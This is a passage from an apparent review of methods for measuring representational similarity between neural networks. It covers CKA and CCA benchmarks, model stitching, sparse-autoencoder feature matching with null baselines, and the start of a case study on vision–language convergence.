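Kornblith and colleagues proposed the best-known positive control in 2019. If two networks have the same architecture and different random seeds, layer 5 of the first should resemble layer 5 of the second more than it resembles any other layer of the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score identified the matching layer. They then repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, using activations from four positions within each sublayer.

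| Score | Correct layer, convolutional networks | Correct sublayer, Transformers (range over four positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| CCA (mean) | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| Guessing | about 11% | about 8% |

The convolutional results helped make CKA the usual choice. Mean CCA did worse than guessing, so it must have systematically preferred wrong layers. This may be because CCA's chance level rises with layer width, so a wide layer is likely to be picked as the match regardless of what it computes. On the Transformers, whose layers all have the same width, PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four positions.

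A score can pass this test by detecting only depth. Very wide untrained networks would probably pass too, because their similarity tables also match at each depth. The test also assumes that differences between seeds don't matter, which later experiments called into question.

### Tracking what a layer can do

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a similarity score should both respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They mainly studied BERT, an early Transformer language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 units.

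The specificity test compared five pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds. Under PWCCA, a model's seventh layer was further from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, placing the seventh layer closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance did this only for layers at least four or five away from the seventh.

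To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, smallest first, until its distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It was 80% accurate on the intact last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Score | Components deleted before the score detects it | Probe accuracy by then |
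|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA barely registers the loss of small components, even when the probe needs them.

Ding and colleagues then combined the two requirements. They chose the representation with the highest accuracy in a set as the reference, and computed the distance and the difference in accuracy between it and each of the others. A good score should rank the representations by distance in the same order as by accuracy difference, which gives a high rank correlation.

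| What varies between the language models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed and layer | probe, questions and answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| seed and layer | probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| seed and deleted components | probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
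| pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The first two rows make every score look better than it is, because probe accuracy and distance both change with depth. A score that only counted the layers between two representations would probably do well on them.

The HANS row is more informative. HANS is a set of sentence pairs on which simple rules, such as counting shared words, fail. A hundred BERT models, fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds, performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances between the models' representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. So PWCCA's apparent oversensitivity to the seed partly reflected real differences in behaviour.

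No score did well in the last two rows, or in a similar test on image networks with corrupted photographs, where the correlations were at most 0.06. Ding and colleagues suggest the reason is that accuracy varied too little between these models. Procrustes was the most consistent score overall. It came within 0.02 of the best score in each of the first four rows and was the best in the fifth.

### No single best score

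*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 scores on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (such as networks of papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests check whether similarity falls as models diverge in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others use groups of five models, with training data that differ between groups in the share of wrong labels, the reliability of a planted shortcut or the amount of distortion. A good score should rate models within a group as more alike than models from different groups. The sixth checks that similarity falls as the number of layers between two representations grows.

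CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. The best score on images was Jaccard similarity, a relative of mutual k-NN that divides the number of neighbours two models share by the total number that either model has. Procrustes ranked in the top half in all three domains, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out. Individual results varied even more. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1.00, but its correlation was only 0.11 on the image network ResNet18. CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly in ResNet18 but scored 0.38 in BERT, where the best of the 24 scores reached only 0.64.

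The shortcut figures are areas under a precision-recall curve, whose chance level depends on the number of groups. A score that ranked pairs at random would get about 0.44 with two groups of five models, but 0.17 with five groups of five. The 0.38 could therefore be modestly better than chance or no better at all.

Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of score. Scaling both matrices to the same overall size before computing Procrustes distance lowered its result on mislabelled BERT models from 0.86 to 0.49. On a graph network, the same scaling raised the correlation between Procrustes distance and differences in predictions from −0.18 to 0.63.

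In the ReSi results, CKA is a good first choice for language models but not the best measure overall, despite what the layer-matching test had suggested. The models in each training test share an architecture, and therefore a width, so these tests barely address the problem of inflated scores in wide layers. Apart from the layer test, the benchmark uses only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues also assume that different training produces different representations, although they checked that the models behaved as intended.

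### Similar scores and similar computation

Even a well-tested score measures only how a network arranges its inputs, and two networks can arrive at the same arrangement in different ways, as the networks that relied on a single pixel did. Comparing outputs doesn't solve this. Klabunde and colleagues explain in their earlier survey that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes from the final classification layer. But models with the same outputs can still have different representations.

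Agreement between outputs also has a chance level. If two classifiers each label 90% of inputs negative, they will agree on 82% of inputs by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement is from chance to perfect agreement. An observed agreement of 85% is only a sixth of the way.

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher joins the early layers of model A (the sender) to the later layers of model B (the receiver) with a small trainable layer, usually a linear map, and trains only that layer. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, researchers call the two models compatible at the layer where they were joined.

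Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can be stitched together successfully even when they use entirely different information. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, then compared a network that had learned to classify by colour with one that had learned to classify by shape. When they stitched the front of the colour network to the back of the shape network, the result was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

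Shape information might have leaked through the colour network, so they removed the digits. They stitched a network trained on plain coloured squares into one trained on greyscale digits, and trained the joining layer on the squares. Accuracy was 100% at every position, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on digits. They then replaced the first network with random noise arranged in one cluster per class. Stitched into a network trained on ImageNet, this noise gave 97% to 100% accuracy at four of six positions, although the network itself reached 76% on ImageNet. At the two earliest positions, accuracy was below 5%.

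The labels make this possible. Let $m_c$ be the centre of the sender's cluster for class *c*, and $r_c$ a point that the receiver assigns to class *c*. The joining layer only needs a map *T* with

$$m_c\,T=r_c\quad\text{for every class }c$$

Such a map exists whenever the centres are linearly independent, whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues also stitched a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This stitching worked too, especially in the later layers.

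One of their results is weaker than it sounds. They stitched an ImageNet network to a birdsong network and reached 88% accuracy on ten ImageNet classes, above the birdsong network's 78% on its own task. But the stitching succeeded only just before the final classifier, where the joining layer and the classifier together amount to one linear classifier, and accuracy at the first position was 15%. Most of these experiments also depart from the usual method, because the joining layer learns a task that the receiving network never learned. The first colour-and-shape experiment does follow the usual method, and it is enough to support the main conclusion.

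*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to ignoring each model's invariances, which are the input changes that leave its representation the same. A colour network's representation barely changes when the digit changes, and a shape network's barely changes when the colour does. Testing the stitched network on images where colour and digit conflict would therefore distinguish the two networks.

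The training target for the joining layer also affects the similarity score. *Model Stitching* (2022) found unexpectedly high accuracy in small image networks, even when stitching a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that when the joining layer learns from task labels, stitching can rate other layers as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. This happens because the joining layer produces activations unlike any the receiver normally gets. The paper favors fitting the sender's activations directly to the receiver's. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that direct fitting can be too strict because it also penalizes differences that later layers ignore. It proposes matching the receiver's activations from the join up to its next-to-last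 layer.

A stitching result needs several baselines:

| Baseline | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| A network stitched to itself | what the joining layer adds, since this alone raised accuracy for Smith and colleagues |
| An untrained sender | how much of the task the joining layer learns by itself |
| A linear classifier on the sender's activations | how well the sender separates the classes without the receiver |
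| Shifted labels, or clusters of noise | whether any well-separated clusters would do |
| Inputs on which the cues conflict | whether both networks use the same cue |

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using an untrained sender to measure "unwanted learning". Failure to stitch is ambiguous too, because training may have missed a good map. For example, in their experiments on ImageNet and birdsong, Smith and colleagues trained each joining layer for only 20 passes through the data and didn't tune the settings.

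### When training targets the score

One can also train for similarity directly. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) tried this in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, using EEG recordings from 19 people who imagined five movements. They trained a network to tell the movements apart, with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded high CKA between different people's representations. On held-out data, they made a table of distances between the five movements for each person. They measured agreement as the average rank correlation between two people's tables. The noise ceiling was the average correlation between one person's table and the mean table of the others.

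| Weight on CKA | Held-out agreement | Noise ceiling | Agreement divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 | 0.326 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.347 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.256 | 46% |
| 30 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 54% |

CKA on the training data rose by about 0.04, but held-out agreement showed no clear gain. Agreement divided by the ceiling still rose from 47% to 54%, because the ceiling fell faster than the agreement, so Notaro and colleagues warn against using this ratio. Their averages come from three training runs per weight, and agreement without the extra term had a standard deviation of 0.085 between runs. The study is therefore evidence that training for CKA didn't help this network on this group of people, but it doesn't show that the training did harm.

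This kind of ceiling is also hard to interpret because a mean table contains less noise than one person's table. If every two tables correlate at *r*, each one correlates with the mean of *m* others at

$$\frac{r\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\,r}}$$

For *r* = 0.153 and *m* = 18, this is 0.34, close to the measured 0.326. So averaging alone could explain the gap between agreement and ceiling, even if people didn't differ systematically.

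Notaro and colleagues also built artificial data with a true agreement of 0.30. A flexible alignment method raised the measured agreement from 0.46 to 0.84 and the ceiling from 0.63 to 0.90. The ratio of agreement to ceiling rose from 74% to 93%, even though the measured agreement had moved further from the true value. Studies should therefore report agreement, ceiling and chance level separately for every condition, and check any score used as a training target against a different score on new data.

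### Choosing a score by the difference it must detect

A researcher can start from a pair of models that the score must distinguish. The suggestions below follow from the tests above and are only starting points.

| Difference to detect | Control to build | Scores to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Corresponding and non-corresponding layers | same architecture, new seed | debiased CKA; also PWCCA if all layers have the same width |
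| Loss of information in small components | a layer with its smallest components deleted | Procrustes, or PWCCA with many more inputs than units |
| Reliance on a shortcut | networks trained with and without one | CKA, Procrustes or Jaccard for images; no score did well in the BERT example |
| Behaviour on unusual inputs | fine-tuned models with different seeds | none is reliable, so compare outputs on those inputs |

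The control should use the same layers, preprocessing and number of inputs as the real comparison. A graded control also gives the power. Take two training runs with representation matrices *X* and *Y*, let *PY* be *Y* with its rows shuffled, and compare *X* with

$$\sqrt{a}\,Y+\sqrt{1-a}\,PY$$

As *a* falls from 1 to 0, the pairing weakens while the variance of each unit stays roughly the same. Debiased CKA falls roughly in proportion to *a*. Repeating the permutation test with new shuffles at each value of *a* gives the smallest *a* at which the test detects similarity at least 80% of the time. If that value is 0.1, a non-significant result for two other models with similar effective dimensions suggests that their debiased CKA is less than about a tenth of the score between the two training runs.

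## Testing whether individual features match across models

Because CKA ignores rotations, even a perfect score between two layers does not show that any neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated units of equal variance. After a random rotation, the correlation between an original unit and a new one is an entry of the rotation matrix. The best match for an original unit among the 768 new ones has a correlation of only about 0.11.

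A claim that two models learn the same features therefore needs a comparison feature by feature. Neurons are the simplest candidates, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often compare the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j z_j(x)\,d_j$$

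Each latent *j* has a direction $d_j$, called its decoder vector, and an activation $z_j(x)$, which is zero for most inputs and positive for the rest. One latent might be active only on legal citations. A second vector, in the SAE's encoder, determines how strongly the latent activates on *x*.

### Finding a partner for each feature

Neurons and latents have no natural order, so a researcher has to work out which ones correspond across models. One way is to run both models on the same inputs and correlate the activations of every feature in one with those of every feature in the other. Another is to compute the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. This needs no inputs, but the vectors must lie in the same space, so it mainly suits two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model.

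The two measures can give opposite results. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular decoder vectors and always be active together. The first happens when one latent is active on "dog" in questions, the other is active on "dog" in statements, and both add the same direction.

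There are also two common rules for choosing partners. Best match pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart, even if several features share the same one. One-to-one assignment uses each counterpart once and maximizes the total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. The two rules give different averages for toy model A and a copy rotated by 45 degrees. Both rotated units correlate most strongly with the category unit, at 0.89, so best match gives an average of 0.89. One-to-one assignment has to pair one of them with the unit for the second distinction, at 0.45, so the average falls to 0.67.

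### The best of many candidates

Either rule searches through many candidates, and the search alone produces similarity. Take a fixed direction in *d* dimensions and compare it with a random one. The cosine averages zero and has a variance of 1/*d*, because the squared cosines with *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1. With *m* random candidates, the number that exceed a cosine *t* is roughly *m*·exp(−*dt*²/2). Setting this to 1 gives the size of the best match:

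$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, slightly above the true average of about 0.14. Chance matches are therefore far below 0.7, the cosine above which many SAE studies count two latents as the same.

Real dictionaries exceed this level partly because their decoder vectors are not spread evenly over all dimensions. If they effectively occupied only 50, the best chance match would rise above 0.5. The vectors may also share a common component, which raises every cosine. A shared component of length 0.5 adds 0.25. Repeating the matching with random directions that have the same covariance as the layer's activations gives a better estimate of the chance level. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions as one way to initialize random dictionaries.

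Activation correlations have a similar chance level, with the number of independent inputs in place of *d*, but correlations between rarely active latents can far exceed it by accident. Suppose a latent is active on 3 of 30,000 tokens, and the other dictionary has 32,768 equally rare latents. About ten of those will share one of the three tokens by chance, and each will have a correlation of about 0.33 with the first latent. Using more text or leaving out rarely active latents addresses this problem.

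### What each null removes

| Null | What it preserves | What a score above it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairing of features | both sets of features | the chosen pairs are more alike than arbitrary pairs |
| Shuffled inputs, matching repeated | each model's activations and the search | features respond to the same inputs |
| Random rotation of one layer, matching repeated | paired inputs, the layer's linear information and the search | individual units correspond, beyond the layer as a whole |
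| Models with random weights, new SAEs, matching repeated | inputs, architecture and the search | the matches depend on what the models learned |
| Dictionaries with random directions, matching repeated | the trained model and the search | the matches depend on what the SAEs learned |

Random pairing is the easiest null to run and to beat. If two dictionaries each contain 16,384 independent random directions, their average cosine after best matching is about 0.14. After random pairing it is zero, with a standard error of 0.0003. The matched score is therefore about 500 standard errors above the null, even though the directions are random. Repeating the matching inside the null also gives 0.14, and the difference disappears. A search over layers needs the same correction.

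Alternatively, a researcher can choose partners on one set of documents and correlate them on another. Pairs that matched by chance then have an average correlation of zero, so the researcher can shuffle the new documents without choosing partners again. This doesn't work for decoder cosine, because decoder vectors don't change with the evaluation text. But a researcher can still match latents by cosine and then test something else, such as when they are active.

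Shuffling inputs shows only that features in different models are statistically dependent. Two neurons that respond to the word "the" will correctly pass this test even if their models have little else in common. For text, the shuffle should again move whole documents.

### Neurons in separately trained networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks on ImageNet from different starting weights, and all four reached about 59% accuracy. They matched units by activation correlation, using both rules. In the first layer, the correlations of the best matches ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The two rules mostly agreed on units with high correlations, but where they differed, one-to-one assignment often gave a much weaker match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for a subspace of faces while another uses five, which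 would leave one unit without a partner.

They conclude that networks learn some features in common and others that are specific to one network, and that units can span the same subspace without matching individually. The near-perfect matches are good evidence of shared features. A correlation of 0.3 is harder to interpret. With so many images it can't be sampling noise, but any two filters applied to the same photographs may correlate somewhat because neighbouring pixels are alike. Matching the units of untrained networks would show how much correlation the pixels produce.

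Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, built the search into their baseline. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron *i* in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model *m*. They then mixed the neurons within each layer of *m* with a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, and found the highest correlation again. The difference, averaged over the other models, is the excess correlation:

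$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixed neuron. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a small language model, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These percentages depend on the choice of 0.5, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold.

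Mixing preserves nearly everything the layer represents linearly, and the mixed neurons are evaluated on the same tokens, so neither shared information nor the number of neurons searched can explain a high excess correlation. This makes the rotation a good null for the claim that individual neurons correspond. For example, if a neuron has a match with a correlation of 1 in a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons, its best match among the mixed neurons has a correlation of about 0.06, and its excess is 0.94.

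The baseline doesn't separate simple features from complex ones. The universal neurons were active on few tokens, and the most common type responded to a single word or part of a word. Such neurons can match because both models use the same vocabulary. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical properties or topics. Running the same search on two untrained GPT-2 models would show whether any of these matches arise without learning. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same baseline at three points during training, which can show when the matches emerge.

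### Comparing how matched latents are arranged

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested a different claim, that two dictionaries might contain different latents but still arrange the ones they share in similar ways. For example, "king" might relate to "queen" in one dictionary much as it does in the other.

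For each latent in one SAE, Lan and colleagues found the latent in the other SAE with the highest activation correlation. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top five tokens shared no word, and latents with more than one partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. They then put the decoder vectors into two matrices, with one row per pair of latents instead of one row per input, and computed SVCCA and RSA.

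SVCCA between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two language models from Google, was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The comparison used only ten random pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

The random pairings rule out the possibility that any two sets of decoder vectors this size would score 0.70. They also show how the chance level changes with the number of latents. In a comparison of two Pythia models, the chance level was 0.05 for 228 latents about time and 0.15 for 24 latents about emotions.

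This null does not repeat the matching, but that is less of a problem here than usual because the matching used activations and the score used decoder vectors, so accidental partners would tend to lower the score. The filters matter more. Lan and colleagues found that dropping the punctuation pairs raised the scores significantly, so 0.70 describes a selected fifth of the latents, not the whole dictionaries. Random pairing also cannot rule out that both models simply reflect which words occur together in text. SVCCA ignores how strongly each direction is stretched, and the much lower RSA score suggests that the distances between latents agree only weakly.

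### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

All these comparisons of latents assume that an SAE recovers features of the model rather than of one SAE training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in their random starting weights.

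A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of latents met this standard. In a larger SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Best match and one-to-one assignment gave nearly the same result, so the matching rule doesn't explain the low overlap. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents had clear explanations, so a latent can be easy to describe without being reproducible.

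Such percentages depend heavily on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more overlap after longer training. SAEs trained with an older method, which penalizes the sum of the activations, overlapped more than SAEs that keep only a fixed number of latents active. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% across five seeds, but for an SAE with only 15 latents. A high rate for such a small dictionary is weak evidence that the thousands of finer features in a large one would also match.

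Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run, again with a threshold of 0.7. Latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but few had rates near that. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing more of the unstable latents roughly compensated for their being active less often. Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned fragments of words more often. Because the stable latents matter more, a researcher who finds that 60% of latents match can't conclude that the dictionaries agree on only 60% of what matters for reconstruction and prediction.

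Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are different choices of axes within the same region of activation space. As evidence, they trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents from the decoder vectors of one SAE, and it worked almost as well on another. They also found that the main directions of the unstable latents in one run account for much of the variance of those in another. Some of this overlap is expected by chance. The unstable vectors effectively occupy about 60% of the 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of evenly spread variance. Overlap in a small number of leading directions is more informative.

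### Dictionaries that start from the same weights

Starting two SAEs from the same weights can also inflate the match between them. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder vectors often stay near their random starting values during training. If each decoder vector keeps a cosine of *c* with its starting value in both SAEs, its two trained versions will have a cosine of about *c*² with each other (0.64 for *c* = 0.8), even if training moves them in unrelated directions.

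Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They warn that an earlier study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers probably depends on the shared seed.

A shared starting point might also explain a strange result in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which compared separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. At intermediate layers, 98% of SAE latents had a partner with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Yet an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would. After McCann fitted a rotation between the two layers, the same SAE worked almost as well as on its own model.

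McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates, and that decoder cosine does not detect the rotation. The second claim is puzzling because decoder vectors are written in those same coordinates, so a random rotation should rotate them too. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents in 512 dimensions, the best cosines should then be below 0.2. A value of 0.92 must come from something the SAEs share that does not come from the models, and identical starting weights would be enough to produce it. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would show whether they are the cause.

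The rotation's success is better evidence of similarity, but only for the layer as a whole. It shows that one dictionary can describe both models, but not that an SAE trained from scratch on the second model would learn the same latents. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) call the first property translation and the second concept consistency. In their experiments, training for one did not reliably produce the other.

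### Dictionaries trained on untrained models

Even when both latents in a match have a clear interpretation, such as "names of rivers", this is weak evidence of learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent and then used it to judge where the latent was active. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models. The scores fell nearly to chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

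The random and trained models differed in the range of tokens their latents responded to. In random models, most latents were active on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas later layers of trained models had latents that responded to a wider range.

Many SAE latents could match between two untrained models. A transformer with random weights still gives the word "river" a characteristic vector, so an SAE trained on it can learn a latent for that word. An SAE trained on a second random model can do the same. The two latents would be active on the same tokens, so their activation correlation could be close to 1 although neither transformer has learned anything. Decoder cosine would not detect this match, because the two models represent the word in unrelated directions.

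Lan and colleagues ran part of this control. They compared SAEs from Pythia-70m with SAEs from a version with random weights everywhere except the embeddings. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. However, their own SAEs generally kept only 2% to 4% of pairs, compared with 20% to 30% for public SAEs trained on far more text, so short training explains part of the low figure. The control also compares a trained model with an untrained one. A comparison between two untrained models is needed too, because Mahner and colleagues found that untrained image networks can match each other well but match trained networks poorly.

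A baseline can also randomize the SAE's dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder vectors at random values, or kept them at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, and trained the rest of the SAE. The best of these baselines averaged 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. One popular kind of SAE explained 67% of the variance in this data but recovered only 3 of the directions with a cosine above 0.8, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that there are true features to match.

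### Testing what matched latents do

A stricter test is whether matched latents have the same effect on the model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) studied the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, using five SAEs with different seeds per setting. Li matched latents between SAEs one to one by decoder cosine similarity. To test a pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from every position in the layer, ran the later layers, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same for the matched latent. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two output changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first.

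| Setting | Both cosines above 0.7, of 2,560 pairs | Passed, of 2,560 pairs | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with cosines that high failed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, counting latents by cosine alone would overstate the number with matching effects by about two thirds.

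Li also shuffled the partners among the sampled latents. Of 4,608 shuffled pairs, none passed, while 54, 230 and 356 of 512 correctly matched pairs did in the three settings. This looks like overwhelming evidence, but the shuffled pairs had almost no chance of passing. Let *c* be the decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between the two latents' activations, and *r* the ratio of their overall strengths. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error is

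$$1+r^2-2rc\rho\;\ge\;1-(c\rho)^2$$

An error of at most 0.25 requires *c*ρ to be at least 0.87. Shuffling gives most latents a partner that points in a very different direction, so nearly all pairs will fail. The error at the output closely followed the error at the layer. The result rules out the idea that any two latents would pass, but it doesn't test the search for partners, because Li reused the stored matches instead of searching again.

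Two other controls did repeat it. In the first, the second SAE had random decoder vectors, and none of the 9,600 pairs passed, but such vectors were very unlikely to reach a cosine of 0.87 anyway. The more demanding control used SAEs trained on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations. These SAEs could learn the layer's main directions, but only 1 of 5,120 pairs passed. This is the best evidence in the study that the matches depend on more than the layer's covariance.

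Li also checked whether a latent without a good partner had been split over several latents in the other SAE. A weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE rarely reproduced such a latent's effect, succeeding for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs in each setting. Unstable latents may occupy the same subspace in every run, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, but a shared subspace is not enough to reproduce what a latent does on each input.

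### Intervals for whole dictionaries

One-to-one matching hides partial correspondence, so Suvorikova and colleagues let each latent match several in the other dictionary. They weight latents by energy (average squared activation) and look for a way to transport the energy of one dictionary to the other with a low total penalty. The penalty for moving energy between two latents is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is again the cosine between their activations. In one example, two latents both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy.

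The method also gives confidence intervals, which account for using the same documents to estimate the costs and the weights. In a small model trained on children's stories, the average cost between SAEs was 0.026 higher for stories about families than for stories about animals. The 95% interval, 0.023 to 0.030, accounts for the choice of documents but treats the five trained SAEs as fixed. The standard error from the choice of seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents, and an interval based on the seeds ran from 0.016 to 0.037. In three larger models with ten seeds each, the intervals included zero.

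An interval of this kind measures precision and doesn't provide a chance level. Unrelated latents have a ρ above zero because activations are never negative and the method does not center them. In the small model, 16 of 64 latents were active at a time. Two unrelated latents that are each active on a quarter of tokens, always at the same strength, have a ρ of 0.25 and a transport cost of 1.5, compared with 2 when ρ is zero. Observed costs were about 1.03 to 1.05. Measuring how much of the difference from 1.5 is real agreement would require shuffling the documents for one SAE and solving the transport problem again, because selecting low-cost partners also lowers the cost by chance.

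### Agreement between seeds as a ceiling

Suppose two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds share 42% of their latents, and SAEs trained on two different models share 38%. Most of the 62% that are unmatched across models would have had no match even if the models had been identical, so it would be wrong to conclude that 62% of the features are specific to one model. Agreement between seeds is the positive control, and a cross-model rate is informative only when compared with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds whenever researchers evaluate an SAE.

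The control has to match features the same way the cross-model comparison does. Paulo and Belrose's 42% figure comes from cosine similarities of encoder and decoder vectors, which can't be compared between two different models without a map between their layers. If the cross-model comparison uses activation correlation, the comparison between seeds must use it too, with the same text, dictionary size and threshold. All the SAEs should start from different weights.

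With several SAEs per model, a researcher can test only the latents that reappear in nearly every run. If a latent is stable in model A but has no match in any of ten SAEs trained on model B, the missing match is probably not due to an unlucky seed. But searching ten SAEs instead of one gives ten times as many candidates, so the null baseline has to be computed over all ten as well.

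## A worked case: do vision and language models converge?

Two vision models given the same photographs are guaranteed to agree to some extent. Comparing a vision model with a language model largely avoids this problem, because one receives only photographs and the other only captions. If the two models still arrange the items in similar ways, the most likely reason is the subject matter that the photographs and captions share. The best-known universality claim of recent years rests on such comparisons. By late 2026, five groups had analysed many of the same models and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

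### The hypothesis and its evidence

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained on photographs or captions converge on one statistical model of the world that both describe. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and captions correspond to the shadows. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations suit many tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

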